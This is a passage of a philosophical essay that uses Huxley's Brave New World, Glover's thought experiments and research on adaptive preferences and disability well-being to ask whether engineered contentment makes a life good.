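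Yu's own explanation is that people have more desires than philosophers' examples mention. He discusses Faith, an air force pilot who could either become an astronaut, as she has long wanted, or take a pill that replaces this desire with an equally strong one to remain a pilot. If we count only these desires, the two options are equal. But Faith probably also wants to keep the desires that are central to who she is, and not to have her mind altered artificially. The pill would frustrate both of these further desires, giving her a reason to refuse it.

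This explains well why most readers would refuse, but it does not protect everyone. Zinke points out that an engineer could first remove a person's desire not to be altered, then remove their other desires without going against anything they still want. The World State does not need to remove any desires, because it starts with embryos.

### The contented stone-roller

Glover designed Sisyphus Mark Three to show that weighting desires by their strength does not solve the problem, although it might seem to, since the desires added in the example could all be weak.

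In the Greek myth, Sisyphus has to roll a stone up a hill for ever and hates it. The American philosopher Richard Taylor imagined giving him a compulsive desire to roll stones, so that he would at least be doing what he wanted. Glover noticed that this second Sisyphus might still wish to be rid of his compulsion, as an addict might. He therefore imagined a third Sisyphus, altered by genetic engineering or behaviour therapy so that he wants to roll stones and is pleased that he wants to. A critic of this third Sisyphus's life can no longer appeal to inner conflict.

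A theory that counts only the strength and satisfaction of desires will always favor the controller's proposal to turn you into this man, because the controller decides how strong the new desire is and so how much satisfying it counts. Suppose your desire to shape your own life has a strength of 10, and he gives you a desire to roll stones with a strength of 30, along with plenty of stones. You gain 30 and lose at most 10. If your own desire had been stronger, he could have made the new one stronger too.

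### Replies to the controller

Parfit used another example to reject this way of counting. Someone injects you with an addictive drug, and you then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. You always have a supply. Neither the desire nor the injections are pleasant or painful, and going without hurts only if you wait more than an hour. Almost nobody believes that the first injection has made your life better, but a theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that it has, because it gives you a strong desire every day and you satisfy all of them.

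Parfit suggested counting only "global" preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and as an addict you would prefer to be cured. The cravings you would have each morning add nothing, because you took them into account when you formed that preference. Parfit showed that ignoring every desire a person would prefer not to have would go too far, because people in great pain would prefer not to have the desire for the pain to stop, and that desire matters.

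This works for the addict because he regrets the change, but neither Sisyphus Mark Three nor a Beta regrets theirs. Parfit thought you should consider the preferences you would have in each possible life, and that the best life is the one that would fulfil the strongest of them. In his example, you could spend an evening reading *King Lear* or going to a party. If you would be very glad to have stayed in with the play but only mildly glad to have gone out, staying in is better for you. A critic can therefore say that a contented Beta might have been better off with another life, since she might have been even gladder of it. But the controller can also meet this test, by making Sisyphus gladder of his stones than you have ever been of anything.

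In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), the German philosopher Christoph Fehige imagined painting the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. He doubted that creating and satisfying this desire would benefit her. His view, which he called antifrustrationism, is that a satisfied desire is no better than no desire, and that what matters is avoiding frustrated ones. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer compared a similar idea to a ledger in which each new desire is a debt and satisfying it only pays the debt off.

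Antifrustrationism gives the hundred extra desires in the table no value, which seems right. It also explains why the drug doesn't make the addict better off. But it ranks deleting the four unmet desires ahead of meeting any of them, so it gives no reason to create new desires but encourages removing unmet ones. It also implies that a life in which every desire is met would be no better for the person than never having existed, and that a life with even one lasting frustration would be worse. An antifrustrationist would therefore have little objection to a World State with no frustrated citizens, but would consider an empty planet just as good.

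*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* defends a related but less pessimistic idea. On what it calls preference-affecting views, it is good to satisfy the desires people have, but there is no point in creating desires in order to satisfy them. It considers a pill that would make a happy man abandon his spouse, friends and career for a solitary life of reading science, which he would enjoy even more. If he does not want to take it, the extra enjoyment cannot make up for what he would lose, because the attitudes that would value it exist only if he takes the pill. This answers the controller better than anything Parfit or Fehige offers. It helps less with the World State, where the engineers shape people before they have any attachments to lose.

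Glover considered a more complex utilitarianism that ranks desires by the role they play in a person's life. He liked both espresso and talking to people, but no amount of espresso would have made up for losing conversation with some of his friends. He could contemplate losing his taste for coffee quite calmly, but would have done a lot to resist losing his pleasure in his friends. On this view, deleting four desires might be harmless or disastrous depending on which four, and the controller could not make up for removing your desire for self-direction by giving you a strong enough urge to roll stones.

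However, roles can change along with desires. Stone-rolling has the same role in Sisyphus Mark Three's life that friendship had in Glover's, and Sisyphus would not give it up for any amount of conversation. Glover saw that the complex view was unstable. If a desire's role matters only because the person cares so much about it, an engineer can make the person care that much about stones. If self-direction and friendship matter more than stones regardless of what anyone cares about, the view is now an objective standard and no longer recognisably utilitarian. Glover did not choose between these two positions, but he still believed that quality often should not be sacrificed to contentment.

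### Evidence that reports adapt

People's reports about their lives can adjust to their circumstances without anyone engineering the change. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in rural Bengal. Sen concluded that the widows had come to regard poor health as normal and no longer complained of it.

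Those figures cannot establish this by themselves, since the widowers might really have been sicker. Sen later compared reported illness with an independent measure, life expectancy, in *Health: perception versus observation* (2002). He noted that people in Kerala lived longer than people in any other Indian state but reported the most illness, while people in Bihar, who had much worse health care and shorter lives, reported the least. Self-reports alone would therefore make Bihar look healthier than Kerala. People with more schooling and better access to doctors are probably quicker to recognise an illness.

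Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of people's happiness to drift back towards its earlier level after a change in their lives. The study most often cited for it is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims: Is Happiness Relative?* by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978). They asked 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22 to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00 and the comparison group 3.82, a difference that could be due to chance. The paralysed group averaged 2.96, which is higher than many people would guess but clearly lower than the other two. The study doesn't show that people adapt to everything, and because the researchers questioned each person only once, they could not measure how anyone had changed.

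Later researchers followed the same people for years and found that they adapt to some events more fully than to others. The psychologist Richard Lucas (2007) used German and British household surveys to track people who became disabled, and found that their life satisfaction fell and recovered little. Lucas and colleagues (2004) found that Germans who lost their jobs had not fully regained their former satisfaction even after they were working again. By contrast, the rise in satisfaction after marriage faded within a few years on average.

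When people's ratings of their lives recover, they may feel better, or they may have lowered the standard they use. Neither change cures an illness, but a hedonist should welcome the first as a real improvement, while the second changes only the rating.

### The weight approval keeps

People in real societies adapt only partly to their troubles. They go on minding unemployment and disability for years, so if they say they are content, that is some evidence that they are free of the troubles people do not get used to. A Beta's approval in *Brave New World* is weaker evidence, because Mond's engineers set out to remove this link between trouble and complaint.

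Even in the World State, though, a complaint would be informative. Suppose that conditioning is slightly imperfect, so that 99.9 per cent of people would approve of a good life there and 98 per cent would approve of a bad one. One Beta's approval would still be almost no evidence that the life is good. But 2 per cent would complain of a bad life and only 0.1 per cent of a good one, so a complaint is twenty times as likely if the life is bad. Helmholtz's discontent may therefore be stronger evidence than the contentment of a whole factory, unless he is just unusual. Mond sends such people to islands, which removes the most informative witnesses from the population that visitors are likely to ask.

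The inhabitants' approval also affects what outsiders may do. Closing the soma factories would make millions of people miserable, and their misery would be as real as anyone's, however they acquired their tastes. That is a strong reason to leave them their pleasures, or at least to change things slowly and with their agreement. It is not a reason to create another generation with the same tastes, unless creating desires in order to satisfy them is a benefit in itself. Anyone who thinks it is should also be willing to take Parfit's addictive drug, which would give them a strong desire for another dose every morning and a steady supply to satisfy it.

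## Whether the preferences were formed freely

Sumner thought that a person's satisfaction with her life should be her own, but he left open what that requires. Critics of the World State need an answer, because they often dismiss its inhabitants' preferences as manufactured by other people. Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* that everyone's values come from influences on their development. Glover applied the same thought to Huxley's novel, challenging anyone who objects to its conditioning to explain why it is worse than our own society's more haphazard methods.

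Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether a preference is a person's own, and three examples help to assess them. The first is a Delta who likes her factory work, and who hates books and flowers because nurses gave her electric shocks. The second is Bernard Marx, an Alpha who works on sleep-teaching and so knows how conditioning operates. He is too short for his caste, women laugh at his advances, and he despises the games and casual affairs that everyone else enjoys. The third is a present-day woman whose parents made her take piano lessons, and who now loves to play.

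### Adaptation behind a person's back

Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes* (1982) uses the term "adaptive preference" for only one of the ways in which options shape what people want. It is painful to want things you cannot have, and a drive to reduce the pain can lower your opinion of them without your noticing, or "behind my back", as Elster puts it. He contrasts this with character planning, in which a person sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to want something else, as Stoics and Buddhists advise.

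The results can differ too. A man in an imperfect marriage may dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or learn to appreciate his wife's good points. Elster thought that adaptation usually works in the first way, by downgrading what is out of reach, and often goes further than it needs to. But in most cases, only the history of a preference can show which process produced it.

He also distinguished adaptation from learning. Suppose a farm labourer moves reluctantly to the city and comes to prefer it. If he has learned something about city life, he should still prefer it after going back to the farm. If he has only got used to the city, his preference is likely to reverse once he is home. This test is useful but not conclusive, since addictions can also be hard to reverse.

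Elster tentatively turned the idea into a formal condition. If a person strictly prefers option x to option y when one set of options is open to her, and strictly prefers y to x when a different set is open, her preferences are not autonomous. The condition allows her to become indifferent between x and y, or to stop being indifferent, but not to reverse her preference. A fox who gives up on grapes has no reason to change his mind about whether raspberries are better than strawberries. In a grimmer example, a free civilian would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, and would rather be free than either. Once inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free.

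Elster admitted that he could not define an autonomous want, but he offered a way to rule out adaptation. If someone wants to do something and knows she is free to do it and free not to, necessity cannot have produced the want, because she has no need to talk herself into liking something she could stop doing.

The pianist passes easily, because she keeps playing even though she could give up the piano tomorrow. Bernard does worse, because his contempt for popular pleasures depends on his chances of getting them, like the fox's opinion of the grapes. When he brings the Savage to London, he becomes fashionable, women accept him, and success largely reconciles him to his society, although he still criticises it. When the Savage refuses to appear at a party, the guests turn on Bernard and he is miserable again. Helmholtz is a more convincing dissenter, because he succeeded in sport and love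 and lost interest anyway.

The Delta has no other work to choose, so the condition cannot show that she formed her preference freely. If Mond opened every job to her, she would probably stay where she was, and she would then meet the condition too easily, because it rules out sour grapes but not other ways of tampering with wants. Elster therefore treated manipulation by other people separately, quoting a passage in which the political theorist Steven Lukes mentions *Brave New World*. Elster doubted that real rulers can produce desires on purpose, but thought that any such manipulation could be "condemned out of hand" on grounds of autonomy. That judgement needs qualifying, because the pianist's parents also set out to shape her wants, hoping that she would come to love music.

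### Learning where a preference came from

One way to separate the parents from the nurses is to ask what the person would think of the process. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's version of this test. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman bans no process in advance, because he argues that someone could autonomously want to form her preferences by any process a critic calls corrupting.

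Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, admits that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques of the crotchety old teacher who taught him. A child who would have resisted those lessons seems to fail the test, even though her adult love of music looks like her own. Christman also concedes that what someone would have thought in an imaginary situation may depend on irrelevant accidents.

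In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) defines autonomy as deciding for yourself what is valuable and living by that decision. He agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, but argues that it does so through covert influence, meaning a cause that can explain a preference only as long as the person is unaware of it. Being unconscious is not enough to make a process undermine autonomy, since hunger and sleepiness also arise without a conscious decision and make nobody less free.

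His example is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. In the interval people want ice cream, and if asked why, they would talk about how good it is. A viewer who finds out about the frames may discover a reason of her own for wanting ice cream, or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. In either case the hidden frames no longer fully explain her attitude. Similarly, the fox cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because he can't reach them.

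If Bernard's contempt is sour grapes, it too has a covert cause, while the pianist knows how she came to play. The Delta's case is less clear, because her fear of flowers does not depend on secrecy. She could learn its cause and still be afraid, just as someone can remember which dog bit him and still fear dogs. In the novel, the Director of the hatchery explains the shocks to students whom the same system conditioned. The sleep lessons fit Colburn's account better, since people repeat the recorded slogans as if they were their own reasons, but the World State does little to hide those lessons either. Colburn need not conclude that the Delta is independent, because he claims only that the absence of covert influence is necessary for independence, not that it is sufficient. But then his account leaves out whatever is wrong with conditioning people openly.

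Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, denies that Colburn has shown anything wrong even with the covert cases. He separates what caused a preference from what justifies it, and what first caused it from what sustains it. A hidden frame in a film may have first made a filmgoer want ice cream, but she may still want it because she likes it. For Bruckner, an adapted preference is acceptable if the person would endorse it after reflecting on both what she prefers and how she came to prefer it. This test handles the pianist's case well, since she can decide that she is glad of the lessons despite the teacher.

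The table applies each test to one preference of each person.

| Test | The Delta's liking for her work | Bernard's contempt for popular pleasures | The pianist's love of playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster: is she free to do otherwise? | No, though she might stay if she were | No, and his contempt fades when he gets the chance | Yes |
| Christman: would she have resisted the process? | Probably not, if she can reflect on it at all | Probably, if he saw the envy in it | Perhaps, if the teacher was harsh |
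| Colburn: must the cause stay hidden? | Mostly not | Yes | No |
| Bruckner: would she endorse it on reflection? | Probably | Probably not | Yes |

Bernard's contempt does worst on the tests, and the Delta does almost as well as the pianist. The philosopher David Enoch's distinction between two values of autonomy helps to explain this. Roughly, nonalienation is living by commitments you accept as your own, and sovereignty is having the final say over your life. The last three tests mostly detect alienation. Bernard is alienated from much of his life. The engineers made sure that the Delta would not be alienated, but she lacks sovereignty.

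### When the judgement is conditioned too

Asking for a person's appraisal only helps if the appraisal is her own. Colburn discusses an example by the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Some theories locate autonomy in higher-order wishes like this one, which are about what desires to have. On those theories, she would be more autonomous if she overcame her reluctance and washed the dishes. Friedman thought that the reluctance might be more authentic than the wish to be obedient, since her upbringing gave her that wish.

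The same problem arises at every level of endorsement. Suppose a Beta likes her job, and a critic asks whether she endorses liking it. She does, but her sleep lessons taught her what to admire as well as what to enjoy. The critic must then ask whether she endorses her standards of admiration, and she will answer using other standards from the same lessons. The questions either go on for ever or stop at a judgement that nobody has checked.

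Christman recognized that manipulators could shape an entire life coherently, and that severe enough conditioning might leave people identifying with their desires even after they learned the source. To guard against this, he rules out influences that inhibit self-reflection. This rule applies to the Delta, because the technicians damaged her brain before birth. It is less clear how it applies to a clever Alpha, who can reason as well as any critic but starts from the premise that stability matters most. If planting that premise in a small child inhibits reflection, teaching a child that freedom matters most might do so too.

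Mond is the hardest case for anyone who relies on these tests. He knows the forbidden books and how the hatcheries work, and as a young man he chose to train as a Controller rather than be exiled to an island. He still endorses that decision while admitting what he gave up. Someone could object that his standards were also conditioned, but the pianist's standards came from her parents and her school, so a rule that discounts every conditioned judgement would discount hers too.

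A more promising reply is that freedom is a matter of degree, measured by how easily a person's judgement could have turned against the people who shaped it. Children often give up the piano, and many decide that their parents were wrong about religion. Parents, teachers and friends influence them in different ways, and they meet other ways of life as they grow up. The World State makes nearly all these influences push the same way. By this measure, a family that cuts its children off from outsiders is closer to the World State than most families, which seems right.

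Glover's account of good parenting supports this reply. He thought it unrealistic to ask parents not to influence their children, but reasonable to ask them to let children make more of their own decisions as they grow older. Parents may encourage some desires over others and help children develop abilities, but they may not set out to impair abilities, for instance by choosing genes that would leave a child unable to read. Training a baby to scream at the sight of a book has much the same effect. However, this objection does not apply to a World State that gives everyone a good brain and a library, and only ensures that they are born with modest tastes.

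### Whether adaptation is the fault

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, questions the whole search for a faulty process. He argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are bad, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are bad.

If "adaptive" covers every preference that a person's options have shaped, it covers some that Elster did not object to, such as those of the Stoic, who deliberately fits his wants to his options. Elster also described people whose preferences do the opposite of adapting, such as a man who would rather be in London when he is in Paris and in Paris when he is in London. This man has no more control over his wants than the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

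The claim is harder to assess if "adaptive" means only that a preference changed without the person noticing. Elster mentions someone who fails to get a promotion and decides that the top job was not worth having. An unnoticed drive may have changed his mind, but the change could easily do him good. The prisoner in the other example may come to prefer being a guard to being free through a similar process, but the result is appalling. Most of the difference comes from what guards do. If the prisoner had reached the same preference by careful thought, it would be no better, and he might be more to blame.

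One of Elster's points still holds, though. It is circular to justify keeping the grapes from the fox by saying that he doesn't want them, when he doesn't want them because he expects never to get them. Mond would be reasoning in the same circular way if he defended making people into Deltas on the ground that Deltas like being Deltas. The flaw is in the argument rather than the preference, so Dorsey could accept Elster's point. A critic who thinks the preference itself is bad needs a different reason, such as damage to well-being, which the philosopher Serene Khader uses to define the troubling cases.

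### What autonomy leaves out

Schermer grants that the World State's engineering is in a sense a form of human enhancement, since it makes people content. But she thinks that in gaining happiness they lose autonomy, self-determination and an important part of their humanness. Elster agrees that this exchange can be bad, and in discussing the Industrial Revolution he argues that some gains in autonomy are worth a loss of satisfaction.

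The idea of loss fits some enhancements better than others. An adult who takes a pill to make herself enjoy a dull job may give up some of her power to decide what she cares about. A Delta never had that power, so the engineers did not take it from her in the same sense. They prevented her from developing it, but a critic who calls this a loss must compare her with the person she might have been, and the critic already thinks that person's life is better.

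Glover examined two ways of valuing autonomy and found that neither fills this gap. Libertarians treat autonomy as a limit on what people may do to each other. That limit does not protect people who do not yet exist, so parents could choose a painful genetic disorder for their child without overriding anyone's decision. Other people want to maximise autonomy, and might preserve someone's future freedom by stopping her from taking a highly addictive drug now. They would object to the disorder only to the extent that the pain kept the child from acting freely. Creating Sisyphus Mark Three, who is perfectly free, is not wrong on either view.

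Glover still thought autonomy was a powerful objection to controlling people whose lives are already under way. Slaves designed to like slavery feel no frustration, so a critic cannot object on that ground. Glover therefore concluded that an autonomous life is valuable whether or not it makes anyone content. A critic who accepts this can condemn the slavery, but only by claiming that it is good for people to run their own lives even if they would never miss doing so. Examining how the slaves' preferences arose cannot establish that claim.

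## Whether the lives lack something good

Critics who say that running your own life is good for you, even if you would never miss it, are applying an objective standard, one that does not depend on what people want. They can accept that a Beta is happy and would endorse her upbringing if someone explained it to her, and still hold that her life lacks something. They then have to say what it lacks, and why their answer is more than a description of their own lives.

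### The World State and Nussbaum's list

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up the best-known list of such goods. She names ten central capabilities, things a person must be able to do or be to live with dignity, and holds that a just society brings every citizen up to a minimum level of each. People need only have these capabilities, and can decide for themselves whether to use them. For example, someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat.

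The table compares her list with life in Huxley's novel.

| Capability | In the World State |
|---|---|
| Life of normal length | People stay youthful until about sixty, then die quickly |
| Bodily health | Excellent, though technicians make most women sterile |
| Bodily integrity | Little violence, but no freedom to bear a child |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Training for work; the Controllers lock up old books and censor science |
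| Emotions | A friend scolds Lenina Crowne for seeing only one man for four months; nurses give children éclairs beside the dying so that they will not fear death |
| Practical reason (planning your own life) | Technicians settle the plan before birth |
| Affiliation | Constant company, but each caste learns to look down on others |
| Living with other species | Deltas learn to hate flowers |
| Play | Abundant |
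| Control over your surroundings | No vote and no choice of work |

People in Brave New World have good health and plenty of play, but their capabilities for thought, emotion, practical reason and political control are missing or stunted. Nussbaum does not let a surplus of one capability make up for a shortfall in another, so more play cannot compensate for having nobody to love. Mond disagrees, because he thinks stability was worth the loss of art, science and family.

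A World State could still pass Nussbaum's capabilities test if it gave everyone a good brain, a library and modest tastes, held elections and allowed marriage. Its people would be able to read Shakespeare, vote and fall in love, but almost nobody would bother. Nussbaum could reply that a person with no interest in love lacks the capability for it, but she would then be judging what people want as well as what they are able to do.

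### Perfectionism and the Human Zoo

Perfectionists directly judge what people want and do. They think a good life develops and uses human powers, such as reasoning, making things well and caring deeply about others. This idea goes back to Aristotle and underlies Kass's complaint that Huxley's people are stunted in their humanity. For a perfectionist, a library that nobody visits adds almost nothing to anyone's life. Technicians have left Epsilons with few powers to develop, and Alphas are content to waste the many they have.

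The weakness of the view is that people also have powers to bully, deceive and bear grudges, and hardly anyone thinks that exercising those makes a life better. A perfectionist has to pick out the powers worth developing, and cannot do so just by pointing to human nature.

Glover's Human Zoo is a hard case for both standards. Its stone-rollers and marzipan builders are free, contented and different from one another. They need not lack anything on Nussbaum's list, since any of them could stop and go into politics. They may also be developing their powers. Glover allowed that Sisyphus Mark Three might have a project of self-creation, training for ever more stupendous feats of stone-rolling. Glover thought the fault was that such people want too narrow a range of things.

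The objection that lives are of low quality matters most to someone deciding which people to create. Glover observed that one world could be much worse than another even if both had equal liberty and were reached by equally free choices. Someone who cared only about freedom and variety would have no reason to prefer a world of friends, gardeners and scientists to the Zoo.

But narrowness cannot be the whole complaint, because cellists and chess champions lead narrow lives too. Glover seems to have seen this, since he included among the Zoo's inhabitants people who spend their lives "writing articles about meaning". One difference is that a cellist plays with other people, for an audience, and learns from those who played before her. Nobody in the Zoo, as Glover describes it, does anything with or for anyone else. If the marzipan builder had an apprentice, some rivals and a crowd for each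 new tower, the Zoo would begin to look like a town whose residents have unusual hobbies. Much of the complaint therefore seems to be that the inhabitants lack relationships, which are already on Nussbaum's list. To judge whether anything else is wrong with building in marzipan, a critic might follow John Stuart Mill and ask people who have built in both marzipan and stone.

### Khader's definition

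Serene Khader, an American philosopher who writes about international development, builds an objective standard into the definition of an adaptive preference. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), a person's preference is adaptive if it conflicts with her basic flourishing, she formed it in circumstances bad for flourishing, and she might well give it up if she had better circumstances and a chance to think it over. A typical case is a woman who goes hungry because she believes the men in her family deserve the food more.

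Khader prefers this definition to one based on lost autonomy, partly because tests of autonomy pick out the wrong preferences. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, uses female genital cutting as an example. One woman may want to be cut and another may not, though neither has thought about it. Only the first woman's preference seems to need questioning. A third woman may think carefully and choose cutting because she cannot marry without it and cannot live securely unmarried. Her reasoning is sound, so her preference would pass a test of reasoning, although something is clearly wrong with her situation. Khader also fears that development workers who think of poor people as lacking autonomy will stop listening to them.

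Khader's definition fits part of the World State. Lenina prefers casual affairs to attachment, which conflicts with flourishing on most accounts, and she learned this preference from recordings played while she slept. She also falls for the Savage, which suggests that she might change her mind in another society. The definition is harder to apply to a Delta, whose brain technicians damaged before birth. Better circumstances and a chance to reflect might not change her preference, which would then fail Khader's last condition. The definition therefore works least well for the people the engineers altered most. Khader assumes that people generally want to flourish, which is a reasonable assumption about villagers but may not hold for people altered before birth.

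### What disabled people report

The experience of disabled people is the strongest evidence against trusting objective standards. Many lists of goods include abilities that some disabled people lack. Non-disabled people have often concluded that lives without those abilities must be bad, but many of the people living them disagree. A critic who dismisses a Beta's contentment because her life lacks something may be making the same mistake.

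Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people and found that 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Outsiders tend to guess lower. In a 1978 study, kidney patients on dialysis rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed it would be 0.39. The Independent Living Institute lists a 1990 study in which patients with spinal injuries rated themselves about as depressed as the general population, but hospital staff consistently thought they were more depressed.

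Patients might overstate their happiness, either to avoid seeming to complain or because they remember the good moments best. To test this, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week the devices beeped at random, about every 90 minutes during the day, and asked how the person felt at that moment, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy group 0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. A study of this size would probably have detected a gap of 0.23, so any real difference in mood was probably small. Patients also described their own moods accurately, whereas healthy people who imagined being on dialysis underestimated how well patients adapt.

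The patients were less reliable about how they would have felt if they had never been ill. According to the British Psychological Society, they predicted that their mood would have been much better, but the healthy group's moods suggest otherwise. People can therefore report accurately how they feel and still misjudge how they would have felt in another life.

These results do not show that disability makes no difference. In *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*, Hiller (2023) reviewed the research and found that disabled people in wealthy countries are mostly satisfied with their lives, but less so on average than other people. In a large survey from 1990, over two-thirds of disabled people were satisfied, but disabled people were more than four times as likely as others to be dissatisfied. Social conditions explain much of the gap (73 per cent in one British study). Hiller doubts that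 they explain all of it, because pain and poor sleep also lower people's ratings. In *The Disability Paradox Explained*, the Reeve Foundation complains that 82.4 per cent of American doctors think disabled people have a worse quality of life. On Hiller's evidence, the doctors are right about the average, but this does not justify disbelieving a disabled patient who says their life is good.

### Barnes on silencing witnesses

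The American philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that a physical disability does not by itself make a person worse off, although it can be good or bad for them depending on the rest of their life. Hiller thinks the averages count against this view. He also reports that Barnes now says her book should have dealt more fully with the empirical research.

Barnes's argument about testimony does not depend on the averages. Suppose a blind woman says that her life is as good as anyone's, and a sceptic replies that she has merely adapted to being blind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) explains that if an adaptive preference is a preference for something worse, the sceptic has assumed that blindness is worse, which is what she denied. He needs evidence that does not rest on that assumption. Without it, Barnes warns, he will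 use the idea of adaptive preference to dismiss the people best placed to correct his prejudice.

*Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, found that adults with Down syndrome rated their lives more highly than carers or relatives did on their behalf. The review suggests that the adults may have little to compare their lives with, and that carers may be comparing those lives with their own. The second possibility is as good a reason to doubt the carers' ratings as the first is to doubt the adults' ratings.

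Barnes's argument also applies to the Betas. A critic who calls a Beta's contentment adaptive because she lacks deep attachments has assumed that lacking them is bad for her. Readers may also overestimate how much she would miss them, as healthy people overestimate how miserable dialysis makes patients.

### How the two cases differ

Disabled people often describe how they get the goods that outsiders think they lack. Connie Panzarino, an American art therapist who was mostly paralysed, wrote that she ran her own practice, had a lover, made art by mouth and took her blender out to dinner so that she could eat lobster with friends. In *Disability and the Goods of Life*, Campbell, Nyholm and Walter (2021) compare four common types of disability with four goods (happiness, rewarding relationships, knowledge and achievement) and argue that disabled people can in principle attain all four. Huxley's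 citizens have happiness, but their rulers deliberately restrict the other three. A blind person who cannot see paintings can still love music, but a Beta who has been trained to avoid closeness has no other way to get it.

This argument depends on describing goods broadly, and no agreed rule settles how broadly to describe them. If "aesthetic experience" covers both painting and music, Mond could say that it also covers the feelies, the World State's films with added touch and smell. Instead, he says that the rulers sacrificed high art and put agreeable sensations in its place. He therefore agrees with the critic about what is missing and disagrees only about whether the sacrifice was worth making.

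Disabled people's ratings also vary with their circumstances. In the 1990 survey, 86 per cent of people with slight disabilities were satisfied, compared with 49 per cent of those with very severe ones. The gap between disabled and non-disabled people is also smaller in wealthier European countries with better social support. If disabled people had learned to approve of anything, their ratings would not vary in this way. Mond's engineers aim to remove this variation by making an Epsilon as pleased as an Alpha.

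Social pressure also works in opposite directions in the two cases. A Beta who calls her life good is repeating what she heard from a loudspeaker as a child, whereas a disabled person who says the same usually contradicts what the people around her believe.

People disabled from birth are the closest real comparison to the Betas, because they have never known another life. Some studies find that adults with spina bifida or cerebral palsy are as satisfied as anyone else. Hiller suggests that they built their identities and preferences around the disability. The Betas did something similar, but nobody designed the preferences of people with spina bifida to keep a factory running, and people with spina bifida can still pursue love and knowledge.

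Barnes limits her claims to physical disability, as Carter notes in *Minority Minds*, but the technicians cause intellectual disability in the lower castes. Most people think it would be wrong to disable someone deliberately, and many philosophers take this to show that disability is bad. Barnes replies that it may be wrong for other reasons. It interferes with someone's life without her consent, she may turn out to dislike the result, and adjusting to it is hard. An embryo in a bottle has no earlier way of life to adjust from, and conditioning ensures that the adult will like the result. That leaves only the lack of consent, and parents who choose healthy embryos also act without the embryos' consent. If it still seems wrong to stunt an Epsilon, the most likely reason is that it deprives him of something good, though Barnes would suspect that people who feel this way assumed from the start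 that it does.

### Whether judging means interfering

A standard that ignores what people want seems to encourage others to override their wishes. Terlazzo objects that Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences gives people only one of the two kinds of respect they are owed. Critics have similarly accused Western feminists of treating women in poor countries as dupes of patriarchy whose preferences can be ignored.

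Nussbaum's focus on abilities answers part of this charge, because a government can give people the ability to do something without forcing them to do it, as when it opens a library. Khader's definition also gives outsiders a reason to talk to people before acting, because they cannot otherwise find out whether someone would change her mind. Begon adds that a person may be reliable on one question and not on another. A Beta, for example, could be right that she is happy but wrong about what her society owes her.

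Parfit suggested a further reason for restraint. He thought a good life might require both worthwhile activities and a strong desire to engage in them, and that neither would be worth much alone. On that view, making a Beta sit through *King Lear* would do her no good, but her engineers would still have harmed her by ensuring she could never enjoy it.

### Whose list

Mond's defenders can say that any such list merely records what its author's culture admires. Nussbaum's revisions give them some support. Earlier versions of her list included the use of all five senses. Since she held that a flourishing life requires every capability on the list, she had mistakenly required of everyone something that only most people can do, which implied that blind and deaf people could not flourish. From about 2000 she asked only that people be able to use the senses, imagine, think and reason.

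The same episode shows that evidence can correct a list. Disabled people's lives gave her a reason to reword one item but did not discredit the rest. *Assessing the relative importance of key quality of life dimensions*, an Australian study, found that disabled people generally ranked safety, self-care, control and independence above vision, hearing and mobility. The World State takes away people's control while protecting their eyesight, which the study's participants generally ranked lower.

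A more cautious critic can keep only the items that people in very different societies support. Glover admitted that some of his own values might have meant little to a medieval European, and self-creation would probably have to be dropped. But the critic cannot demand unanimity. Glover discussed a proposal by the American legal theorist Bruce Ackerman to leave children's genes to a lottery that excluded only traits that every living person considered a disadvantage. Glover pointed out that one person who believed suffering is ennobling could then stop painful disorders from being excluded.

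A short list of goods with wide but not unanimous support might include health, safety, the chance to form lasting attachments, the use of an undamaged mind and some say over your own life. This list gives us grounds to condemn stunting embryos and training people against love. It doesn't settle whether people need tragedy, whether the Palanese live better than we do, or when a society has too many marzipan towers. Nor does it give a Victorian grounds to condemn the present for its divorces, since people who may divorce can still form lasting attachments.

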